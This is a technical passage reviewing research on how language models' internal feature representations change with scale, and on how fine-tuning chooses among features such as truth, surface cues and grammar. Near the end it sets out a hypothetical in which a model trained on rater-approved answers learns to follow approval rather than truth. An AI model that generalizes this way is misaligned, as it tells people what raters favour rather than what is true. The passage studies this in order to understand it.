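Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, measured directions instead of neurons. The study used 205,200 short stories depicting 171 emotions and Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For each emotion, Hollowell averaged the activations two-thirds of the way up the model, subtracted the average for all stories, and removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

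In the base models, the first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for 31.6% of their variance at 2 billion parameters, 29.8% at 9 billion and 26.7% at 27 billion. Hollowell had preregistered the opposite prediction. The *participation ratio*, which estimates how many directions effectively share the variance, rose from 6.9 to 8.4. The first component tracked human ratings of an emotion's pleasantness about equally well at every size.

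The emotions did not become easier to tell apart in the larger models, although this pattern looks like features spreading out into extra room. A classifier that assigned each new story to the nearest emotion average did about equally well at all three sizes. Hollowell notes that other researchers found better separation in larger Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, so the result may be specific to Gemma 2 or to these stories.

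The spread slightly changes the components' relative standing. The first component, which captures the most prominent distinction between emotions, had 2.5 times the variance of the second in the smallest base model and 2.0 times in the largest. However, these models differ in training as well as size. Google trained the two smaller ones by *distillation*, which means training them to imitate a larger model, and the largest from scratch.

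### Simple features take up more variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that features don't always take up as much space as their usefulness warrants, so differences in activation length don't necessarily reflect how useful the features are. They trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the number of ones among four other bits was odd.

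The networks learned to output both features perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. The first two principal components separated inputs by the easy feature alone. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing after the networks had fully learned it, especially while they were learning the hard feature.

For a yes-or-no feature present in half the inputs, the variance is a quarter of the squared length of the activation difference. A feature with more variance therefore has a longer activation difference, and a probe trained on ambiguous data will tend to pick up that feature. This gives a mechanism by which features that a model learns easily become more prominent in its activations than harder features that matter just as much to its output.

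The order of learning explains part of the gap between easy and hard features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Networks can also compute hard features in more ways, so they may represent intermediate results instead of the feature itself. When the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its four bits, the gap disappeared. *Representation biases* (2025) also attributes only part of the gap to the order of learning, and it cites similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

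Frequency had a similar effect, with features present in 10% of inputs taking up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. If the inputs used for measurement had the same imbalance, some of this gap follows from how variance is calculated. Even if both features shifted activations by the same distance, the rarer one would account for only 36% as much variance (0.1 × 0.9 against 0.5 × 0.5).

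Networks do not always represent simple features most strongly. Some image networks represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Transformers, the networks used in current language models, represented sentence structure most strongly in one part of the network and the identity of particular nouns in another. One common training setup produced a slight bias towards hard features.

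Lampinen and colleagues found that deeper networks usually had a larger gap between easy and hard features, while width made little difference. If language models behave the same way, adding layers would widen the gap in favour of simple features. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, so the result casts doubt on the idea that depth favours abstract features but doesn't refute it.

### Frequency thresholds for facts

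In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of frequency in real language models. They studied factual relations, such as a musician's instrument or a country's largest city. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a linear map from the model's activations for the subject (say, Miles Davis) to the activations from which it predicts the object (trumpet). They then used the map to edit the subject's activations to try to make the model name a different object, such as the guitar. The share of edits that worked is the relation's *causality* score.

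They also counted how often each subject and object appeared together in training sequences. For the OLMo models, this meant searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms. The correlation between this count and the causality score was 0.82. Above a certain average count, relations nearly always had a score above 0.9, whether the model reached that count early in training or late:

| Model | Co-occurrences needed |
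|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models may need fewer examples to form a linear representation. If so, relations whose terms appear together between 1,000 and 4,000 times would be linear in OLMo-7B but often not in OLMo-1B. Three models are too few to establish this, and one of them, GPT-J, had different training data. The correlation between frequency and linearity also may not be causal, since the facts that people mention most may be simpler in other ways.

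A model can answer a factual question correctly without representing the fact in this linear form. With examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average, far below the threshold.

A lower threshold would make more features linearly accessible without reordering the existing ones, because the most common features would still come first. The frequency explanation therefore fits a stable ranking well, because models of different sizes trained on the same text have the same most common features in their data. It also implies that changing the training data could alter the ranking even when changing model size does not. The near-identical probe rankings across Qwen, Llama and OLMo models don't test this very well, since all three families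 are trained largely on web text.

### More layers to compute with

Extra dimensions alone cannot make every feature linearly accessible. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate with days. In the plane of the circle, a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest because Tuesday and Thursday lie between them. To make that grouping linearly accessible, the model has to compute it and represent it along another direction.

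The earlier example of "Spanish code or English prose" shows how one more layer can do this. Let S be 1 for Spanish and 0 for English, and C be 1 for code and 0 for prose. No weighted sum of S and C gives the feature, but a layer can add a neuron whose output is S + C − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

feature = 1 − S − C + 2 × neuron

equals 1 for Spanish code and English prose, and 0 for the other two combinations. A probe on the next layer can read the feature with a weighted sum of three numbers.

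Some abstract features need many such steps. To judge whether exactly two of five cities are in Germany, a model has to look up each city's country and then count the German ones. The depth explanation predicts that features like this become readable only in models with enough layers, while a cue such as capital letters gains little from extra layers. Unlike the capacity explanation, it predicts that abstract features will rise in the ranking.

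The evidence that depth drives the measured trends is weak. Binding, such as tracking which task goes with which name, becomes readable between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The larger model has fewer layers (16 rather than 24) but is twice as wide. When Wu and Wei compared models with the same number of layers, the larger model also had lower error. Neither improvement therefore required extra depth, though depth could still matter for features that need more steps than these models can perform.

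Larger models also seem to pass features from layer to layer in a simpler way. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) studied three GPT-2 models. At each layer, they added a small push along the direction for a concept such as toxicity or irony, and measured how much it shifted the concept's final score. They then used a linear model with only 32 dimensions to predict the relative effect of the push at each layer. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2 model, 0.81 in the middle one and 0.995 in the largest.

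If a change to a feature passes through later layers almost linearly, a feature that one layer computes should remain easier to read in the next. But Nettasinghe and Joseph measured the effect of pushes rather than probe error, and they did not establish why the fit improves. All three models are small by current standards. The concepts they tested were all fairly abstract, so the results are no reason to expect abstract features to benefit more than surface cues.

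### Late layers organized for prediction

A model makes its prediction with the *unembedding*, a matrix that turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* introduces Subspace PGA, a metric that tests whether the distances between a layer's activations reflect the directions the unembedding uses more than they reflect random sets of the same number of directions.

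In seven Pythia models and three from other families, the agreement at the best layer was 9 to 24 standard deviations above chance. Models with at most 1,024 activations per token gradually lost the agreement in their late layers during training, even while their predictions kept improving, whereas models with at least 2,048 kept it throughout. In the small models, a few dominant directions had moved away from those the unembedding reads. The agreement returned when Xu removed these dominant directions, so they had been masking predictive structure that was still present.

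This could explain why probing for truth at the last layer instead of the best one raised Wu and Wei's error much more in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which is 896 activations wide, than in the largest.

Under this mechanism, scale should partly reorder features in late layers, where those that help predict the next token should become more prominent relative to those that dominate in small models. These features need not be abstract. The language of a passage affects almost every next token, while whether its author is lying affects few. For the same reason, scale should increase the linear accessibility of grammaticality more than that of sycophancy.

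Results from *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which followed features of the unembedding through training, complicate this picture. Some features peaked early and then faded in Pythia models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, while nearly all persisted in the 6.9-billion model. Xu found a similar contrast between small and large models, but Xu's metric groups the 1-billion model, with a width of 2,048, with the large ones. In the similarly sized OLMo-2-7B, most features emerged late, so size alone doesn't determine the pattern.

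*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* shows that a geometric property can accompany a change in performance without causing it. In tests on 108 models, a low effective rank of the unembedding, meaning that it uses few independent directions, often accompanied a late decline in the performance of small models. Low rank did not cause the decline, since some models with low rank showed none.

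Metrics based on distance can also miss directions that matter. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), Xu changed the final activations along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. The directions help distinguish the leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". A feature can therefore score low on such metrics and still determine what the model predicts, as the hard feature did in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

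Early layers may follow the opposite trend. Hollowell compared each emotion's direction with the unembedding to find where the word for that emotion ranked among 256,000 tokens. The typical word was in the top 10,000 from the start in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, but did not get there until layer 23 of 46 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model seems to represent emotions in a form unrelated to the words for them for the first half of its layers, although the difference could also be because the smaller models were distilled.

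### Which mechanisms would change the ranking

| Mechanism | Effect of size on probe error | Effect of size on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Less interference | Falls for most features, and most for rare ones | Little, apart from features that had no room before |
| Frequency and simplicity | Falls for features too rare for a small model | Little, if the training data stay the same |
| More layers | Falls for features that need many steps | Abstract features rise |
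| Late layers organized for prediction | Falls mainly near the output | Features that help predict the next token rise |

The probe ranking of 37 features stayed nearly constant across models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. This fits the explanation that larger models have less interference, while the training data sets the order of the features. It is evidence against abstract features rising steadily in the ranking as models gain layers, but not against a sudden rise at some minimum size, such as the one below about 1.5 billion parameters for binding and for whether a model can recall a fact. The comparison didn't include models smaller than 1.7 billion parameters, so it could have missed much larger changes in the ranking among them.

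## How fine-tuning chooses among accessible features

The stable probe ranking matters for behaviour only if fine-tuning picks features roughly as a probe does. There is a mathematical reason to expect this when fine-tuning barely changes a model's weights. Fine-tuning then amounts to a regression on fixed features, which learns the most prominent ones first. Larger weight changes can reshape the features, which makes a probe of the original model a weaker guide to what fine-tuning will learn.

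### Fine-tuning as regression on fixed features

Let f(x; θ) be a model's output for a text x, such as the log-odds of answering X rather than Y, where θ stands for all the weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + δ and δ is small, then

f(x; θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · δ

The gradient ∇f describes how the output responds to each weight. It depends on the text and the pretrained weights but not on δ, so fine-tuning becomes a linear regression with the gradient as its fixed inputs and δ as its coefficients. Researchers call this the *lazy* regime. For the weights of a linear final layer, the gradient is the activations that a linear probe would read, so training only that layer is the same as fitting a linear probe.

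Two features are enough to show what gradient descent does in this regime. Let u be 1 if a text has the intended feature and −1 if it doesn't, and define v in the same way for the unintended feature. Suppose the activations are (au, bv), so the two activation differences are at right angles and have lengths 2a and 2b. The label is u, and the output of the linear layer is αu + βv, where α and β start at zero. In a conflict case, u and v have opposite signs, so the model follows the intended feature if α is greater than β. Training on squared error in small steps gives

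dα/dt = a²(1 − α − ρβ)

dβ/dt = b²(ρ − β − ρα)

Here t is training time in suitable units and ρ is the correlation between the two features in the training data. At the start, α grows at the rate a² and β at the rate ρb². If the features are strongly correlated and the unintended one has twice the activation difference, the model at first learns it almost four times as fast as the intended one.

In an ambiguous training set, ρ is 1 and the two brackets are identical. The coefficients then grow in the ratio a² to b² until they add up to 1. With b = 2a, they stop at 0.2 and 0.8, and further training changes nothing because the model already fits every example. A mass-mean probe weights the two features in the same ratio.

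If conflict cases make up a share q of the training data, ρ is 1 − 2q, and the only solution that fits every example is α = 1 and β = 0. But if b is much larger than a, the model first learns the unintended feature and then slowly unlearns it, at a rate of 4q(1 − q)a². Unlearning takes about nine times as long with 1% conflict cases as with 10%, so a developer who stops early may keep the unintended feature. The unintended feature's larger scale also limits the step size to roughly 2/b², so the number of steps needed to unlearn it is roughly proportional to (b/a)²/q, where b/a is the relative prominence of the two features.

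### When fine-tuning reshapes the features

Full fine-tuning also changes the layers that produce the activations. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Kumar and colleagues that, compared with training only the final layer, full fine-tuning can perform better on inputs like the training data but worse on unfamiliar ones. A likely reason is that a gradient step changes a layer's response only to inputs that overlap with the training examples. The final layer adapts to the new activations, but other inputs still produce activations close to the old ones.

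Anguita and colleagues worked out when a network reuses its pretrained features and when it reshapes them. They studied *diagonal linear networks*, which multiply each input by a hidden weight and then by an output weight. An output weight changes faster during training when its hidden weight is large, so fine-tuning initially learns faster from inputs that mattered in pretraining. The network can also reshape its features by changing the hidden weights.

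When many solutions fit the data, training selects the one with the smallest value of a certain penalty. For example, suppose features A and B always occur together in the fine-tuning data, so any coefficients that add up to 1 fit. In pretraining, A had a coefficient of 4 and B a coefficient of 1. The penalty, and hence the solution, depends on the regime:

| Regime | Penalty on the new coefficients | Solution for A and B |
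|---|---|---|
| Lazy, depends on pretraining | Squares, each divided by the size of the pretrained coefficient | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Squares | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Absolute values | All splits without negative coefficients tie |
| Rich, depends on pretraining | Between the first and third | Favours A |

"Rich" means that the network learns new features and favours solutions that use few of them. Anguita and colleagues proved that a network can't have both the strongest preference for few features and the strongest dependence on pretraining. If the penalty on a coefficient grows as the coefficient's *p*th power and shrinks as the *s*th power of its pretrained value, then *p* is between 1 and 2, *s* is between 0 and 1, and *p* − *s* is at least 1. Full dependence on pretraining (*s* = 1) therefore requires a squared penalty (*p* =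 2).

The fine-tuning regime depends on the scale of the initial weights. Large initial weights throughout the network make fine-tuning lazy and independent of pretraining. Fine-tuning is richer when the early layers start with smaller weights than the later ones. One test used an image network pretrained on 98 classes of pictures and fine-tuned on two others. Shrinking the early layers' weights at the start of pretraining improved the network's generalization after fine-tuning.

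Of the regimes in the theory, a linear probe resembles only the lazy regime that depends on pretraining. The theory doesn't establish which regime a large language model is in, and it was tested on image networks and small Transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Across the 37 features, the probe and fine-tuning rankings had correlations of 0.63 to 0.85, so how prominent a feature is after pretraining matters in language models but is not the only influence on fine-tuning.

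### Codelength and the share of conflict cases

A fine-tuned model may use a poor feature even when a better one is accessible and fits the data better. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues reported that BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". The model had learned that sentences with the same words imply each other. This rule gave the wrong label for 10% of the training examples with such overlap, and in other work probes had recovered who did what to whom from BERT with more than 90% accuracy.

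Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities determine which feature a model uses. One is the relative extractability of the two features:

R = codelength of the unintended feature / codelength of the intended feature

The intended feature is easier to extract than the unintended one if R is above 1. The other quantity is the share of training examples that have the unintended feature but not the intended one. These examples are one kind of conflict case. The hypothesis is that models with a higher R need a smaller share of them.

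Half of the initial examples in each dataset had both features and half had neither, so either feature could predict the label. Lovering and colleagues then varied the share of conflict cases, which had only the unintended feature, setting it to 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the training data. They included no training examples with only the intended feature. To measure the unintended feature's codelength, they trained classifiers to distinguish texts with only that feature from texts with neither. For the intended feature, the classifiers distinguished texts with both features from texts with only the unintended one.

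Their first test used a small recurrent network and lists of ten numbers. The unintended feature was always whether the list contained a 2, which took about 400 bits to encode for 200,000 labels. When the intended feature was whether the list contained a 1, it took about 290 bits, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were conflict cases. When it was whether the first and last numbers matched, it took about 398,000 bits, and the network went on making errors even when conflict cases were a large share of the data. (A codelength can exceed one bit per label because the classifiers overfit the early blocks and make confident mistakes.)

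The main test used 20 datasets of English sentences that Lovering and colleagues generated from grammatical templates. The model had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the unintended feature was a surface property such as length, tense or the presence of a certain word. One dataset included the grammatical sentence "No student who was wrong ever resigned". A conflict case was "The student who was not wrong ever resigned", which is ungrammatical because the position of "not" does not permit "ever".

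For each dataset, the researchers found the smallest share of conflict cases that brought a model's F1 score above 0.99. The rank correlation between this share and R was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. A recurrent network with pretrained word vectors had a correlation of −0.58, though it could learn only 11 of the 20 intended features even in isolation. When R was high, the models learned the intended feature without any conflict cases, although the training data gave no reason to choose it over the other feature.

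Relative extractability predicted the share of conflict cases needed much better than the intended feature's codelength alone, whose correlations with that share ranged from −0.08 to 0.48. But for RoBERTa, the unintended feature's codelength alone did almost as well as relative extractability, with a correlation of −0.73. A model's choice of feature may therefore depend at least as much on how easy the unintended feature is to extract as on how easy the intended one is.

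Lovering and colleagues measured these codelengths by training all the weights of their classifiers, rather than only a linear probe, so the codelengths measure how quickly fine-tuning learns each feature separately. They are therefore a natural predictor of what fine-tuning does when both features are available, but weaker evidence about linear accessibility. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability causes the choice, because they compared datasets without changing a feature's extractability directly. All four pretrained models are small by current standards, and only one version of each was tested, so the results can't show the effect of size.

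### The same test with reinforcement learning

Developers also train models with rewards instead of correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment this way with GPT-2. The model continued the openings of film reviews, and a separate model scored the sentiment of the resulting text. The reward was high for positive text if the opening had the intended feature, and for negative text if it didn't.

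| Intended feature of the opening | Unintended feature | R | Conflict cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Starts with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | Contains the added word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign (after any hash sign) | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign (before any hash sign) | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
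| Starts with a dash | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

The last column gives the share of conflict cases in the training data at which the model earned a high reward on new cases of the same kind. This share falls as R rises, as Lovering and colleagues also found for supervised fine-tuning. The first and last rows give the clearest comparison because they use the same two features with their roles swapped. A second set of tasks, in which the reward depended on toxicity, gave similar results with ratios from 0.29 to 3.42.

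The 50% figure in the first row probably doesn't mean that the model learned to count spaces. At that share, only a quarter of the training prompts call for positive text, so a model that always writes negative text is right on the other three-quarters, including every conflict case. As Cruz and colleagues point out, the model's reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply, which suggests that it always wrote negative text.

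They also tested prompts that had only the intended feature, a kind of prompt that never appeared in training. The model handled these correctly without training on any conflict cases when the intended feature was a dash at the start, and it improved with more conflict cases when the feature was the rating. On most other tasks, more conflict cases did not produce the right behaviour. A model can thus learn to ignore the unintended feature when it occurs alone without learning to use the intended one. Similarly, with the 37 features, training on one kind of conflict case did not always carry over to the other.

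Almost all of the features in these tasks are surface cues, so the experiment tests the role of extractability but not of abstractness. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature. They consider this normal practice, but it limits the results to runs that learned part of the task.

### Changing the representation directly

Extractability and use could be correlated because of a third factor, such as how often a feature occurs in pretraining text. Experiments that change the representation but keep the fine-tuning data fixed provide stronger evidence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small Transformers that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. The training text stated geometric relations between 5,175 cities,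 such as distances. Each city appeared only as an identification number, so the models had to infer the map from these relations.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to give the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test examples mixed the two groups, so a model needed to place both on one consistent map. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 of the 278 models exceeded 0.205, the level Yang and Park required as evidence of generalization.

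Neither pretraining loss nor performance on the fine-tuning task predicted which models were good. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the best 15. The median model reached 0.89 on examples of the kind it had trained on, but many models that scored this well failed on the mixed examples. The randomness of fine-tuning mattered less than the pretraining seed, which accounted for 74% of the variation when Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each.

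They intervened on the representation in several ways:

- **Supplying the true map.** They added a vector computed from each city's coordinates to the activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 0.17 to 0.90. With shuffled coordinates, which identify each city but give the wrong geometry, it stayed at 0.17.
- **Copying a representation.** They trained two poor models to match the layer-5 activations of a good one, and kept up this pressure during fine-tuning. Accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27.
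- **Copying behaviour.** They trained the poor models to match the good model's predictions instead. The predictions became more similar, but accuracy on the mixed examples stayed at about 0.07.

These results show that the representation helps cause the difference in generalization, and that fine-tuning can affect two models differently even when their outputs were very similar beforehand. They don't show that linear accessibility is the property responsible. Yang and Park could not identify that property, and simple geometric summaries of the pretrained activations barely predicted the outcome.

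Linear probes gave some indication of how well a model would generalize. Before fine-tuning, Yang and Park trained probes to read the answer to the angle task from each model. Probe performance correlated at 0.32 with accuracy on the mixed examples after ordinary fine-tuning. When they penalized changes to the layer-5 activations during fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.64. The linear picture predicts this difference, because a probe should be a better guide when fine-tuning has to work with the existing features. Under ordinary fine-tuning, models with poor representations reshaped those representations to fit the training examples. Models whose weights changed less tended to generalize better, with a correlation of −0.40 between weight change and generalization.

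Fine-tuning could not always build the missing representation. In another experiment, the pretraining text never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and the models formed two separate maps. Further training on the missing relations blurred the maps together without aligning them, and accuracy stayed at 0.11. Copying the representation of a model that had seen mixed data aligned the maps.

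Part of the result also holds in language models. Yang and Park used ten Pythia models with 160 million parameters and ten with 410 million. Within each size, the models again differed only in their seeds. They taught each model facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that combine two facts, such as which country a person lives in. Copying a strong model's layer-10 representation into the weakest small model raised its score from 0.22 to 0.40, while holding the weak model's own layer-10 representation steady raised it only to 0.26. In the larger models, copying also worked in the last few layers but added little in earlier ones.

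The spread between seeds also makes it harder to compare model sizes. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the combined questions was 0.21 to 0.32 among the smaller Pythia models and 0.30 to 0.54 among the larger ones. The larger models did better overall, but the ranges overlapped.

### Telling eliciting from teaching

Fine-tuning can *elicit* an ability a model already has or *teach* it a new one. The linear picture covers eliciting, where the model already has the right feature and training only has to connect it to the answer. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell the two apart based on the bits a model absorbs from its training labels.

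Their measure uses the same kind of sequential code as online codelength, but trains the model itself rather than a separate probe. As the model meets each new label, its loss on that label is the number of bits needed to encode it, and the model then trains on the example. The *excess description length* (EDL) subtracts what the labels would cost if the model had been as good from the start as it is at the end:

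EDL = Σᵢ (loss on label i before training on it) − n × (final loss on test examples)

Here *n* is the number of training examples. The corresponding quantity in the earlier example of Alice and Bob was 90 extra bits for feature A and 579 for feature B.

Random labels give an expected EDL of zero. A model can memorize them, but this doesn't improve its predictions on test examples, so it has learned nothing that generalizes. Shuffled labels are therefore a useful check on the measurement.

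Suppose two models start at a loss of 1 bit per label, which is chance for a yes-or-no question. Each model's loss falls in a straight line to 0.1 bits and stays there. The first already has the ability and needs 50 examples, while the second has to learn it and needs 800. The EDL per example is:

| Training examples | First model (eliciting) | Second model (teaching) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
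| 100 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 800 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 1,600 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The first model learns everything early, so extra examples only spread the same 22.5 bits over a larger dataset. The second absorbs little from a small dataset, and its EDL per example rises until it has learned the task, by which point it has absorbed 360 bits. According to Donoway and colleagues, the main sign of eliciting is that EDL per example falls steadily with more data, while the main sign of teaching is that it rises at first.

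They report both patterns in arithmetic and reasoning tasks, in experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a TinyStories model. When a model was taught multiplication first, fine-tuning it on a related task became eliciting rather than teaching, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. When they limited how many parameters fine-tuning could change, performance began to suffer at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter in eliciting, and above 1 bit per parameter in teaching.

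*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* offers further evidence that fine-tuning often elicits abilities the model already has. The study found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of the model.

EDL can't show which feature a model has learned. If the intended and unintended features both predict the label in the training and test sets, a model gets the same final loss whichever one it follows. A low EDL on such data means that some predictive feature was easy to learn, but that feature may be a shortcut. To compare the two features, a researcher has to measure EDL on a separate dataset for each, in which only that feature predicts the label, much as Lovering and colleagues did with codelength.

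Even a million more labeled examples would not resolve the ambiguity if all the candidate features predicted the same labels for them. Choosing one of 37 equally likely features takes only log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits, of information, so a few well-chosen examples for which the features predict different labels could in principle be enough if all 37 are already accessible.

### What each pattern of scaling predicts

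If fine-tuning selects features by their relative prominence, its effect in larger models depends on which features gain prominence with scale. The earlier example of a model trained on answers that human raters approved can be extended by adding a surface cue, such as length, as a second unintended feature. The table gives hypothetical sizes for the three features' activation differences, relative to the scatter of the activations. The last two columns show which feature fine-tuning selects when the training data can't separate truth from one of the others.

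| | Surface cue | Truth | Approval | Truth or surface cue | Truth or approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | Surface cue | Approval |
| Larger model, truth gains most | 3 | 4 | 1.2 | Truth | Truth |
| Larger model, all gain alike | 6 | 2 | 2.4 | Surface cue | Approval |
| Larger model, truth and approval both gain | 3 | 4 | 4.8 | Truth | Approval |

If **truth gains the most prominence with scale**, larger models should need a smaller share of conflict cases in fine-tuning, and past some size they should need none. The change may look sudden in tests that record only which feature a model follows, even if truth becomes more prominent gradually.

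If **all features lengthen by the same factor** as models grow, size should not change what a model learns from ambiguous data, because the final coefficients depend only on the ratio of the features' lengths. For the same reason, the required share of conflict cases should stay about the same. The required number of conflict cases could still fall, since larger models need fewer labels to learn a feature.

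A lower pretraining loss would not show which of these patterns holds. In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) ran a small synthetic experiment that trained Transformers on two datasets. The first had more regular structure overall, while the second had more of the structure that a later task required. A score based on pretraining loss favoured the first dataset in all three runs, but in two of them, probes for the task did better on models trained on the second.

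If **truth and approval both become more accessible**, developers who test only against surface cues will see the same result as in the first pattern: the larger model ignores length and gives true answers to most questions. The two patterns differ only when the rater is mistaken, and these cases are harder to collect because someone has to recognize the rater's mistake.

The label law that Wu and Wei fitted gives a rough sense of how large a model might have to be for an abstract feature to catch up with a surface cue. Under that law, a probe covers half the distance from chance to its lowest error after B/√N labels, where N is the number of parameters in billions. Suppose that a surface cue always needs 32 labels, whatever the size of the model. The abstract feature draws level when B/√N = 32, or

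N = (B/32)²

For truth, the fitted B ranges from about 400 in the Qwen3.5 family to 3,400 in Qwen2.5. The features would draw level at about 156 billion parameters with the lower value and about 11 trillion with the higher one.

This calculation isn't a forecast. The figure of 32 labels is invented, and 11 trillion parameters is more than 150 times the size of the largest model that Wu and Wei probed. The crossing points are also sensitive to the exponent. Wu and Wei got 0.47 instead of ½ when they fitted one exponent to all five families. Using 0.47 with the same values of B moves the crossing points to about 216 billion and 20 trillion parameters. Even features that need equally few labels might not be equally prominent in fine-tuning, because the law describes a probe that reads every layer.

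The most consequential assumption is that the surface cue doesn't improve with scale. If the cue followed the same law as truth but with a smaller constant, say B = 100, larger models would need fewer labels for both features, but Qwen2.5 would still need 34 times as many for truth as for the cue at every size.

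## Intended generalization in larger models

If abstract features become more accessible relative to surface cues with scale, larger models should need a smaller share of conflict cases. Tests on grammar and sentence meaning support this prediction for more pretraining text and, less firmly, for more parameters. But a model with 405 billion parameters still picked up accidental correlations from its training data, and in one experiment larger models generalized new facts less than smaller ones did.

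### More pretraining text favours grammar over surface cues

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied how the amount of pretraining text affects which features a model uses. They trained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the released RoBERTa-base, which they estimated was trained on about 30 billion words.

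The 20 ambiguous training sets each pair one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. One linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", which is true of "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not of "Cats who are eating mice purr". One surface feature is whether the sentence contains the word "the". In the training set that combines these two, every sentence with an "-ing" main verb contains "the", and no other sentence does. The test sentences are conflict cases, which have one feature but not the other. They are built from different templates than the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by recognizing a familiar pattern of words.

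The *linguistic bias score* is the correlation between a model's answers and the linguistic feature on the conflict cases. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and 0 if it favours neither. A model that follows the linguistic feature on 90% of the sentences, with its errors spread evenly over both classes, scores 0.8.

A model can only prefer a feature it can learn, so Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on nine control tasks, each with a single feature that predicts the label. Most models, including ones with little pretraining, did almost perfectly on most of these tasks. But models trained on less than 100 million words learned two linguistic features poorly: whether a sentence contains an adjective, and a construction that distinguishes "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep". The researchers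 left out the runs that failed a control.

With no conflict cases in the training data, all the models trained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent linguistic preference, and it too followed the surface feature much of the time. The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with conflict cases labelled by the linguistic feature:

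| Words of pretraining text | Share of conflict cases at which the linguistic feature takes over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly at 0% |

This is what we would expect if the linguistic features were becoming more prominent relative to the surface ones. It also separates how accessible a feature is on its own from how accessible it is compared with others, since models could learn most of the linguistic features after little pretraining but came to prefer them only after far more.

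The outcome also depended on the surface cue. Most models ignored sentence length even without any conflict cases, but found it very hard to ignore capitalized titles. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually ignored the word "the" without any conflict cases.

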